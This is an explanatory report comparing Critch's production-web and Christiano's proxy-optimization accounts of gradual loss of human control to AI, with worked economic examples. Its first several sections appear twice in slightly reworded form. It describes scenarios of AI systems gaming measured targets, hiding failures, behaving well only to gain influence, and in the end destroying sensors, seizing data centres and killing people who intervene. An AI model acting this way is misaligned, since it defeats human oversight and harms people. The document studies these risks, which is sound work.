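# Production-web and proxy-optimization stories of AI failure: how they differ in assumptions, warning signs and remedies

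## What are the two kinds of failure story?

In both production-web and proxy-optimization stories, people gradually lose control of their society to artificial intelligence (AI), although no AI system sets out to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named the production web in 2021. Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people want, wrote the best-known proxy-optimization stories in 2019 and 2021. Both contrasted their stories with a more familiar one, in which a single malicious system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else.

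In a production-web story, companies hand more and more of their decisions to software because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, until as a group they no longer need people as workers or customers. They keep growing and use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Overfishing is a parallel to the production-web story. Several fleets fish the same water, and every captain knows that the stock is shrinking and that a boat that stays in port just leaves its share to the others. So they all keep fishing and the stock collapses, which none of them wanted. One difference is that the collapse also ruins the fleets, because they need fish, whereas a production web that no longer needs people isn't harmed when people do badly.

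In a proxy-optimization story, people set AI systems to improve a metric that stands in for an outcome they want but can't easily measure. For a while both improve. Then the systems find ways to improve the metric that don't help the outcome, or that damage it. By that time people depend on the same systems for information about how things are going.

The proxy-optimization story resembles a school that teaches to the test. Exam results are a fair sign of learning until the school starts working on the results directly, drilling past papers and dropping whatever the exam leaves out. Marks then rise without any improvement in learning. The clearest difference from the fishing fleets is that a school could do this even if it had no rivals. The school is a milder case than Christiano's because a parent can still find out what a child knows by talking with them.

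### The basic terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want that is harder to measure. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) lists examples: reported crimes in place of crimes prevented, reported life satisfaction in place of a good life, and wealth on paper in place of real control over resources. Each proxy is a reasonable rough guide to what it replaces. *Proxy-optimization failure* is the harm that follows when systems optimize a proxy past the point where it tracks what people want.

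The *operator* of an AI system is the person or body on whose behalf it acts, such as the board of an automated company. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants, which is how Christiano defined alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, comparing an aligned system to a human assistant who tries hard to do what an employer wants but may still get it wrong. He gave the same definition on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, with a stock example of a system that lacks intent alignment, in which humanity wants to flourish and the system wants to make sure that there are a lot of paperclips. Participants in the 2021 debate also call intent alignment single-single alignment, because it concerns one system and one operator.

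That definition covers only the operator's interests. An *externality* is a harm that an action causes to people other than those who decide on it, such as factory smoke that drifts over the next town. A system could serve its board faithfully and still cause large externalities.

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards higher scores. *Outer alignment* is the degree to which those scores reward the behaviour people want. Inner alignment, a separate matter, concerns whether the trained system ends up pursuing what the scores rewarded. The school that drills past papers has an outer alignment problem because its pupils do exactly what the exam rewards, and the exam rewards the wrong thing.

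*Competitive pressure* is the business, power or survival that an actor loses by being more careful than its rivals. For example, the captain who stays in port loses the catch to someone else.

### Where the stories came from

The oldest of the main sources is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. It defends an idea he had suggested in a review of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a future economy. Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software, and each decision is sound if the goal is profit. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become the trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. By the end, the economy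 is growing quickly and has no connection to anything a person wants.

Alexander was unsure that this could happen. He described a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to mine steel, but he couldn't see who would pay to set one up. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next ones exist to sell to those companies, and so on, which should tie the chain to human demand. He allowed that a loop might form by accident, or that a hundred layers of suppliers, each deviating slightly from what its customers wanted, might end up far from what people want. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive too abruptly for such an economy to develop around it.

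The same 2016 essay also contains the proxy worry. Alexander wrote that companies have the simple goal of making money, whereas people want them to make money without behaving unethically or creating externalities, which is more complicated and harder to measure. He expected automated companies to get around regulations even better than human-run ones do. Alexander did not treat the two ideas as rivals, though they later became separate stories.

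Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. Part I is a proxy-optimization story. In Part II, AI systems come to seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to gain it. This report compares only Part I with the production-web story. Christiano did not claim that either part was new, and he presented both as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. One commenter, Wei Dai, worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only risk from AI. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

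Critch posted his production-web story on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that the scenario has many powerful actors. A *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, is Critch's term for a process that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps, and his main example is competitive pressure to produce. His several versions of the story differ over which jobs go first and how fast, but all end the same way. He credited Alexander with the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people. Critch added an explanation, missing from Alexander's account, of how such a network could form without anyone wanting it or paying for it. Automated companies make deals faster, so they end up trading among themselves.

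A week later, on 7 April, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He explained that he had written it some months before, that Critch's post had reminded him to put it up, and that the two were "similar in many ways". The two researchers had therefore arrived at similar scenarios separately, though Christiano added that a wider community had shaped his.

"Outer" in the title has the meaning defined above. The AI systems in this story learn to do what their training rewards, which is making things look good to human judges who have many sensors and audits. Eventually, things look good to the judges without being good. Christiano described a world where alignment is somewhat harder and society copes more competently than he expected, yet things still turn out worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those three scales and did not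 offer it as a forecast.

### Two later versions of the production web

Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They sorted society-wide harms from AI into six types according to who is accountable for them. A harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", if no unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. They likened this type to a tragedy of the commons, in which users who each act sensibly on their own account ruin a shared resource, as in overfishing. The production web is their second Type 1 story.

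Critch and Russell changed some details in 2023. The automated companies, which in 2021 aimed, loosely speaking, at "maximizing production", now aim at a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status. Their software picked up these goals by imitating human business leaders. The 2021 versions all end in human extinction, but Critch and Russell allowed for a best case in which people manage to shut the web down and then live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

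Stories about proxies appear elsewhere in the paper, under Type 3, "worse than expected". In one of them, governments adopt software to mediate their negotiations, and the software learns to increase user engagement "as a proxy for good performance". It keeps settling small disputes while the treaties become so complicated that no government can manage without it. Critch and Russell therefore classify the two mechanisms as different types. I think this is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because the types are based on accountability: one company makes the mediation software, while no one in particular is responsible for the production web. Christiano's stories involve a whole economy of companies, investors and public agencies, so by the paper's opening question they would arguably belong in Type 1 with the production web.

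## What are the two kinds of failure story?

Production-web stories and proxy-optimization stories both describe people gradually losing control of their society to artificial intelligence (AI), although no AI system sets out to take it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named the production web in 2021. Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people want, wrote the best-known proxy-optimization stories in 2019 and 2021. Both offered an alternative to the more familiar story in which a single malicious system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else.

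In a production-web story, companies hand more and more of their decisions to software because those that do outcompete those that don't. The automated companies start trading mainly with one another, until as a group they no longer need people as workers or customers. They keep growing and use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Overfishing is a parallel to the production web. Several fleets fish the same water, and every captain can see that the stock is shrinking but knows that a boat that stays in port just leaves its share to the others. They all keep fishing and the stock collapses, which none of them wanted. Unlike the fleets, which need fish and are ruined by the collapse, a production web that no longer needs people loses nothing when people do badly.

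In a proxy-optimization story, people set AI systems to improve something measurable as a stand-in for something they want but can't easily measure. For a while both improve. Then the systems find ways to improve the measure that don't help what people wanted, or that damage it. By then, people depend on the same systems for information about how things are going.

The parallel here is a school that teaches to the test. Exam results are a fair sign of learning until the school starts targeting them directly by drilling past papers and dropping whatever the exam leaves out. Marks then rise without any gain in learning. The plainest difference from the fishing fleets is that a school could do this without any rivals. The case is milder than Christiano's because a parent can still find out what a child knows by questioning the child.

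### The basic terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but find harder to measure. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) lists examples: reported crimes in place of crimes prevented, reported life satisfaction in place of a good life, and wealth on paper in place of real control over resources. Each proxy is a reasonable rough guide. *Proxy-optimization failure* is the harm that follows when systems optimize a proxy past the point where it tracks what people want.

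The *operator* of an AI system is the person or body on whose behalf it acts, such as the board of an automated company. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants. Christiano defined alignment this way in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* and deliberately kept the definition narrow. He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who tries hard to do what an employer wants but may still get it wrong. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he gave the same definition and a stock example of a system that lacks intent alignment, in which humanity wants to flourish and the system wants to make sure that there are a lot of paperclips. Participants in the 2021 debate also call intent alignment single-single alignment, because it concerns one system and one operator.

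That definition protects only the operator. An *externality* is a harm that an action causes to people other than those who decide on it, such as factory smoke that drifts over the next town. A system could serve its board faithfully and still cause large externalities.

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards higher scores. *Outer alignment* is the degree to which those scores reward the behaviour people want. Whether the trained system ends up pursuing what the scores rewarded is a separate question, which researchers call inner alignment. The school that drills past papers has an outer alignment problem, because its pupils do exactly what the exam rewards, which is the wrong thing.

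*Competitive pressure* is the loss of business, power or survival that an actor suffers if it is more careful than its rivals. For example, a fishing captain who stays in port out of caution loses the catch to other boats.

### Where the stories came from

The oldest of the main sources is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote it to defend an idea he had raised in a review of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a future economy. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software, and each replacement is a sound decision if the goal is profit. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become the trucks that haul raw materials. Once this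 has happened everywhere, the economy is growing quickly but has no connection to anything people want.

Alexander was unsure that this could happen. He could imagine a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to mine steel, but he couldn't see why anyone would pay to set one up. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next exist to sell to those companies, and so on, which ought to tie the whole chain to human demand. He allowed that a loop might form by accident, or that small mismatches between what each of a hundred layers of suppliers does and what the layer below it wants might add up to a large one. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive too abruptly for such an economy to develop around it.

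The same essay also contains the proxy worry. Alexander wrote that companies have a simple goal, to make money, whereas people want them to make money without behaving unethically or creating externalities, which is a more complicated goal and harder to measure. He expected automated companies to be even harder to regulate than human-run ones. The two ideas later became separate stories, but Alexander did not treat them as rivals in 2016.

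Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. Part I is a proxy-optimization story, while Part II concerns AI systems that come to seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to gain it. Christiano presented these concerns as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and he did not claim they were new. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only risk from AI. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

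Critch posted his production-web story on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" scenario has many powerful actors rather than one. Critch uses *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, for a process that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps, and his main example is competitive pressure to produce. His story has several versions, which differ over which jobs go first and how fast but end the same way. He credited Alexander with the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people, and he added a cause that Alexander had lacked. In Critch's version, the most automated companies make deals fastest and so end up trading among themselves, without anyone having to want such a network or pay for it.

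A week later, on 7 April, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He explained that he had written it some months earlier and that Critch's post had reminded him to put it up. He called the two "similar in many ways" and added that a wider community had been refining such stories for some time.

"Outer" in the title has the meaning defined above. The AI systems in this story learn what their training rewards, which is making things look good to human judges who have many sensors and audits to help them. Eventually, what looks good to the judges is no longer what is good. Christiano described a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. He did not offer the story as a forecast, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those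 scales.

### Two later versions of the production web

Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper written with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* sorts society-wide harms from AI into six types according to who is accountable for them. If no unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell compare this type to a tragedy of the commons, in which users who each act sensibly for themselves ruin a shared resource, as in overfishing. The production web is one of their two Type 1 stories.

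In 2023, Critch and Russell changed some details of Critch's 2021 production-web stories. The automated companies, which had originally aimed, loosely speaking, at "maximizing production", now aim at a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status that their software has picked up by imitating human business leaders. The 2021 versions all end in human extinction, but Critch and Russell allowed for a best case in which people manage to shut the web down and then live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

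Stories about proxies appear elsewhere in the paper, under Type 3, "worse than expected". In one of them, governments adopt software to mediate their negotiations, and the software learns to increase user engagement "as a proxy for good performance". It keeps settling small disputes while the agreements grow so complex that governments depend on it to handle foreign affairs. The separate headings are only weak evidence that the two mechanisms differ, because the types are based on who is accountable. The mediation software is in a different type from the production web because it comes from a single company. Christiano's stories involve a whole economy of companies, investors and public agencies, so under Critch and Russell's opening question they would arguably belong in Type 1 with the production web.

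Critch restated the idea again in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which explains why he co-founded a healthcare start-up. He now called the process industrial dehumanization. He expected the industries that machines need to build and maintain machines (such as mining, construction, utilities and freight) to flourish as a "machine economy", while the "human economy" of healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment languished. He put the chance that humanity dies out this way at about 50%, on top of a chance of about 35% that people lose control of one of the earliest human-level AI systems and die out sooner. These are personal estimates, for which he gave no calculation.

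The 2024 version adds what Critch called successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected 1 to 10% of people to tolerate the process willingly and to gain power from it until they too were gone. He thought that 1 to 10% of AI developers already felt this way, an impression he based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey. The 2021 versions did not require anyone to accept the outcome, but in the 2024 version some people do, and the AI systems may simply be obeying them.

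### What the stories share, and why readers confuse them

In all of these stories, people lose control gradually. Christiano thought in 2019 that there might never be a definite point when people agree that things have gone wrong, and Critch and Russell's story has a turning point that its characters can hardly perceive. Many AI systems are involved, doing different jobs for different owners. Life also gets better at first, which is much of why nobody stops. The companies in Critch's 2021 post sell so many goods at such low prices that opponents can't make a case against them under antitrust rules based on consumer welfare. In Christiano's 2021 story, people get beautiful new homes and feel, for the first time in a while, that society is changing for the better.

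These stories begin without a plotting machine, but they can still end in force. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story finish by destroying sensors, seizing data centres and stopping or killing the people who try to intervene. They do this to keep the reports looking good, which is what their training had rewarded all along. In the fastest of Critch's versions, armed drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to sign a disarmament deal. Carl Shulman, another commenter on the 2019 post, complained that its wording led people to imagine a takeover without force, and Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state.

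The two kinds of story are easy to confuse because each contains the other's main element. Christiano's stories involve competition throughout. In *What failure looks like*, the states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and in his 2021 story the United States can't halt the machinery unless China halts too. Doubtful objectives appear throughout Critch's, where companies pursue goals buried in large, opaque networks of parameters. Their board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, a problem that would also fit either of Christiano's stories.

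The two stories are hardest to tell apart when they involve profit. Christiano lists profit first among the proxies that stop tracking what they are meant to measure, in this case the value a corporation delivers to consumers. In Critch's story, a company has to earn a profit to avoid being replaced by its rivals. If an automated company prospers while its customers do worse, that alone doesn't show whether the company is pursuing a bad measure or keeping up with competitors.

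## How can competition among automated firms harm people when no firm intends it?

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story that begins when researchers publish an algorithm combining language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build competing "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let the software run their staff directly and even settle quarrels between colleagues. Nobody has done anything reckless so far, and the firms that buy the software are better off.

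Firms that decline to automate start to lose business. In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling of the production-web story, some companies keep human workers out of idealism, but they can't match the prices of fully automated competitors. Eventually almost every company has either automated or closed. MacInnes and colleagues made a similar claim about states in 2024, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

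Competition could displace people gradually or all at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the production web with firms that automate one department at a time, starting with software that suggests prices and purchases, though no firm ever plans to do without people. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar gradual case, in which each firm steadily reduces its human share, and also a sudden one. If an economy has already split into firms staffed only by people and firms run only by machines, an advance in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once, because the whole industry switches when machine production becomes cheaper. A human-only firm might then look healthy until shortly before it failed.

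### How the automated firms close the loop

Automated firms in Critch's story finish work faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, so they tend to pick each other as trading partners. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy. New "precision manufacturing" firms join them and can use robots to build almost anything if they have raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. One firm in the group develops an engineering version of the assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have no human workers, and their former workers have generous retirement packages.

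Critch and Russell point out that plenty of production on Earth already happens without people. An algal bloom, for example, takes energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes produces toxins that harm swimmers. Their diagram of the production web shows a handful of industries that supply one another and are similarly self-contained.

Next, regulators lose sight of what the firms are doing. The firms now trade so quickly that waiting for banks run by people slows them down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. The switch removes the paper trail that auditors got from transactions in ordinary money, though no firm needs to want to hide anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument about checking AI's work. Pressure to scale up makes it "privately rational" for a firm to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified, while a shrinking layer of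 overstretched people takes responsibility for the results. The paper calls the likely end point a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity is explosive but people have lost most of their control.

Meanwhile people come to depend on the goods. By the time everyone is sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. Critch and Russell compare this to species of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. They also compare it to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate or close, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. The oil comparison is good evidence that an industry can resist control while its products are still useful, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the story,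 because oil companies still need human customers and staff.

In the last step, the firms deplete arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Rising prices could harm people before these resources run out. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Korinek and Stiglitz considered in 2018 whether AI that replaces labour and multiplies quickly could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend what they own. A farming family could lose its land because a data centre or a mine can pay more for it. In his 2024 update, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible routes to extinction, separately or together. He thought that if people ceded control, they would most likely do so between 2030 and 2040.

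### What changes between the versions

In the version above, 1a, management jobs are automated first, while in version 1b engineering jobs are. A coding assistant turns plain-language instructions into software, and engineers use it to automate their own projects. Firms still have to strike deals with customers and suppliers, so some use the assistant to produce negotiating software. Later, one firm builds a manager assistant that decides which processes to build next and instructs the coding assistant, and the same web of firms forms.

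Version 1c changes the part played by banks and governments. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, so the firms keep using them. Regulators respond fairly competently, demanding regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend, how the spending relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs too or fall behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes countries offering tax incentives to automated firms because the firms bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. When citizens in version 1c ask for a shutdown, their governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

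Regulators in version 1a don't know enough to act, while those in 1c have much better information but still can't act, because any country that does so alone ends up worse off. Critch's story therefore doesn't depend on the loss of audit trails. In every version, automation increases, human control declines, and eventually no people are left.

Critch also wrote a fast version, 1d, which he called a "flash economy". A company releases bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations, which are businesses run by code. Five of these organizations exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three of the organizations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch thought computer scientists might find this version easier to specify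 in technical terms, because software makes more of the decisions.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch uses the versions to illustrate his idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path, and different people can be in front at different times.

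In the restaurant example, someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch thinks the same could hold for AI: correcting or closing one company might be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions under which all of them operate. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept and commented on the post as tkgilbert, would explain this kind of failure by looking at whether the market has monopolies, where regulation applies and whether unions exist, before looking at what any particular firm did.

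Critch argued that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating up when an open window cools the room, no matter who opened it. Competition plays a similar part in the production web. A firm that slows down to keep people in charge loses orders to faster firms, so its caution has little effect on the economy as a whole. Slow ways of producing things keep disappearing, and Critch counts human labour among them. He therefore thinks one can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will be replaced first.

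Competition has no aims, and Critch thought describing RAAPs as agents would cause more confusion than it was worth. He also did not think all RAAPs were bad. He endorsed a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for market-like competition between providers of AI regulation, which he saw as an attempt to create a RAAP that protects people.

Critch wrote all the versions and chose their endings, so they explain what he means by robustness but aren't evidence that the real economy is robust in this way. One reviewer ranked the post among the most important on AI risk but was not convinced that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, as nearly all the scenarios assume. Large organizations can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that drop their human staff. Both would weaken the loop. The reviewer expected that more work on the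 scenarios could deal with most of these factors. Critch acknowledged earlier research suggesting that competitive pressure differs between industries and has sometimes led to races to the top.

Automated firms have already caused harm together that none of them intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Critch and Russell describe it, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash supports the claim that interactions among many firms' software can cause harm, but not the claim that competition would stop people from intervening.

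### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch wrote that if a version of the production-web story came true, any survivors could explain it in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from control of the world and then from existence.

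Critch regarded the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views as compatible, much as a chemist and a biologist can both describe the same human body correctly. But they lead to different remedies. Someone who takes the agent-focused view might try to give every AI system a strong preference against marginalizing people or killing them off. Someone who takes the agent-agnostic view would be more inclined to reduce competitive pressure and give firms more cooperative ways to deal with each other. Critch thought both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out what a "tolerable level" of competitive pressure would be in any given industry.

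The agent-focused explanation is less natural when every agent has done its job well. A small calculation shows how that could happen.

### Eight firms and a shared water supply

Suppose eight firms share a water supply, and each has an AI that serves its owners perfectly. If a firm expands, its owners earn 10. The expansion also does 16 of harm to the water, and each of the eight groups of owners bears 2 of it.

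Each firm's owners would earn 10 from expanding and bear 2 of the harm that their own expansion causes, which leaves them 8 better off. This is true however many other firms expand, because the owners suffer the harm from those expansions either way. Each of the eight firms' AIs therefore recommends expanding to its own owners. Once all eight firms have expanded, each firm's owners have earned 10 and borne 2 from each of the eight expansions, leaving them with 10 − 16 = −6. If no firm had expanded, they would have had 0.

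| Firms that expand | Each group whose firm expands | Each group whose firm holds back | All eight groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 2 | −8 | −24 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| 8 | −6 | – | −48 |

The total falls by 6 with every expansion, including the first. But the first few firms to expand make a profit, and they don't lose money until a sixth firm expands. If seven firms expand and one doesn't, the owners of the cautious firm lose 14, when they would have lost only 6 by expanding too.

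A single owner of all eight firms would not expand any of them, because each expansion would bring the owner a gain of 10 and a loss of 16. The result therefore depends on divided ownership, but two owners are enough to produce it. If there were two firms and each bore half of the 16, an expanding firm would earn 10 and bear only 8 of the harm it caused, so both would expand and each would end up at −6. In general, this happens when a firm's gain from expanding is more than its own share of the harm but less than the total harm.

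Each AI in this example could show its owners the exact harm to the water and correctly predict that everyone will finish at −6, and its advice to expand would still be right, because the owners control only their own firm. Better sensors or more honest reports wouldn't change the outcome, since no measurement is wrong. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Critch and Russell warned that many separate AI systems, or teams of people and AI, could end up in one, each undoing the others' efforts by pursuing its own. The example assumes that the AIs serve their owners perfectly. Critics of Critch's story object that firms which ruin their own shareholders must have misaligned AIs. Critch replied that boards might order an automated chief executive to stop checking in so that the company could keep up.

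### The same arithmetic with layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model with the same structure, with workers' lost spending in place of polluted water. In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what fraction of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm *s* in wages, but the worker who loses the job then spends less, which reduces the firms' combined sales by *ℓ*. Since the firms share the market equally, the one that automated the job bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

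A firm that maximizes its own profit automates jobs until automating another would no longer raise that profit, which happens at the fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms chose one rate together to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. When both fractions lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

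Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a machine that does a job for 30% of the human wage. They suppose that workers spend half of their income on the industry's products and that laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay. For each job automated, the firm then saves 70% of a wage, while the industry as a whole loses sales worth 35% of a wage. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as many jobs as would be best for the firms jointly. Everyone in the model can foresee this, but the outcome is the same because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Better AI that also produces more per job than people makes the problem worse, because each firm automates further in the hope of taking market share, and these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

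These results come from a simplified model, and the numbers are illustrative. Whether the firms automate too much or too little also depends on what happens to the workers they displace. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and the firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

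The model fits the early part of Critch's story better than the end. Its firms need people as customers, so they harm themselves when they lay people off, and they would all gain from being restrained. The firms in a mature production web sell mainly to each other. Lost human spending would hardly affect them, so *ℓ* would be close to zero, and the gap between what each firm does and what is best for the firms jointly would almost vanish. People could be desperate by then, but the firms would no longer have a shared interest in slowing down.

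### Bargaining, law and people who own nothing

The eight-firm example leaves out bargaining. The eight groups stand to lose 48 between them, so they have a strong reason to agree not to expand, and with only eight firms, each could probably see whether the others kept the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are pessimistic about such agreements in their setting, where there may be many firms, rivals can't observe how far each one has automated, and automation is hard to reverse. The production web looks more like their setting than like eight firms around a reservoir.

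It also leaves out law. A water authority with the power to forbid expansion would solve the problem if the firms couldn't move somewhere more lenient, as they can in version 1c. The authority would have to look at all the firms together, because an auditor who visited only one would find accurate accounts, a profitable plan and a small amount of harm to its owners' water. For this reason, Critch and Russell argue that audits of individual companies won't be enough to prevent harm from the way large numbers of companies interact.

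Most importantly, the example leaves out people who own no firm. Suppose half of the harm from the bad water falls on them instead of on the owners. Each group of owners then bears 1 from each expansion, and when all eight firms expand, each group gets 10 − 8 = 2. Together the owners gain 16, while the other people lose 64. The overall result is still −48, but the owners are better off than if no firm had expanded. A single owner of all eight firms, or eight owners who bargained perfectly, would now expand every firm.

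In this variant, the harm can occur without competition, although competition could still make it harder for a conscientious owner to hold back. People outside the firms would have to pay the owners to stop, and they may have nothing to pay with. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier work of Critch's, describes this situation across a whole economy. Once automated corporations can sustain and expand an economy by themselves, people lose the leverage they had through trade, and most have no power to bargain for humanity's survival. They would then depend on the leading corporations to coordinate on something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people can produce.

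## How can a measurable target improve while people's lives get worse?

The eight firms around the reservoir did harm because each firm's owners decided separately, and better measurement wouldn't have helped. A single AI system with one operator and no rivals can also do harm if it tries to improve a number that leaves out part of what the operator wants. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains why he expects machine learning to make this problem worse.

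His first example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and use it to find whatever would win his vote. Both methods depend on quick, clear feedback. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants gets no feedback on whether their advice was good, so they have to understand the question well enough to know why the advice would be good.

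Christiano describes machine learning as, to a large extent, technologies that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". They can try far more things than a person can, so they widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that give feedback and goals that don't. Besides reported and actual crime, he contrasts persuading people with helping them find out what is true, and making them feel less uncertain with adding to their knowledge. An AI adviser could learn to persuade or reassure people by trial and error, but the feedback wouldn't teach it to inform them.

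People now influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this to matter less as reasoning honed by trial and error gets stronger. In his scenario, companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Advisers persuade investors who want to change the world that they are doing so. The police create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and coercing people who complain, and legislators pass laws that mainly give the appearance of addressing problems.

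### One operator and two goods

A proxy can be a good guide at first and a bad one later. Suppose a clinic with no rivals has an AI that divides up to 10 units of effort between *x*, the number of patients seen, and *y*, the care each patient gets. Welfare is *x* times *y*, so seeing many patients is worth nothing if none of them gets any care. The clinic's operator can measure *x* but not *y*, and tells the AI to raise *x*.

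| What the AI does | *x* (measured) | *y* (unmeasured) | Effort used | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Puts all the idle effort into *x* | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Moves one unit from *y* to *x* | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Moves the last unit from *y* to *x* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Welfare quadruples in the first step because the AI uses idle effort and takes nothing from *y*. After that, *x* can rise only if *y* falls, and welfare drops to zero. The operator sees only *x*, which rises from 2 to 8 to 9 to 10. Nobody has falsified anything, and raising *x* did make patients better off at first.

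The AI also misses the best allocation, 5 units of effort on each good, which gives a welfare of 25. From (8, 2), moving one unit back to *y* would raise welfare to 7 × 3 = 21, but it would lower *x*, so the AI moves a unit from *y* to *x* instead. An operator who could see *y* would have good reason to intervene.

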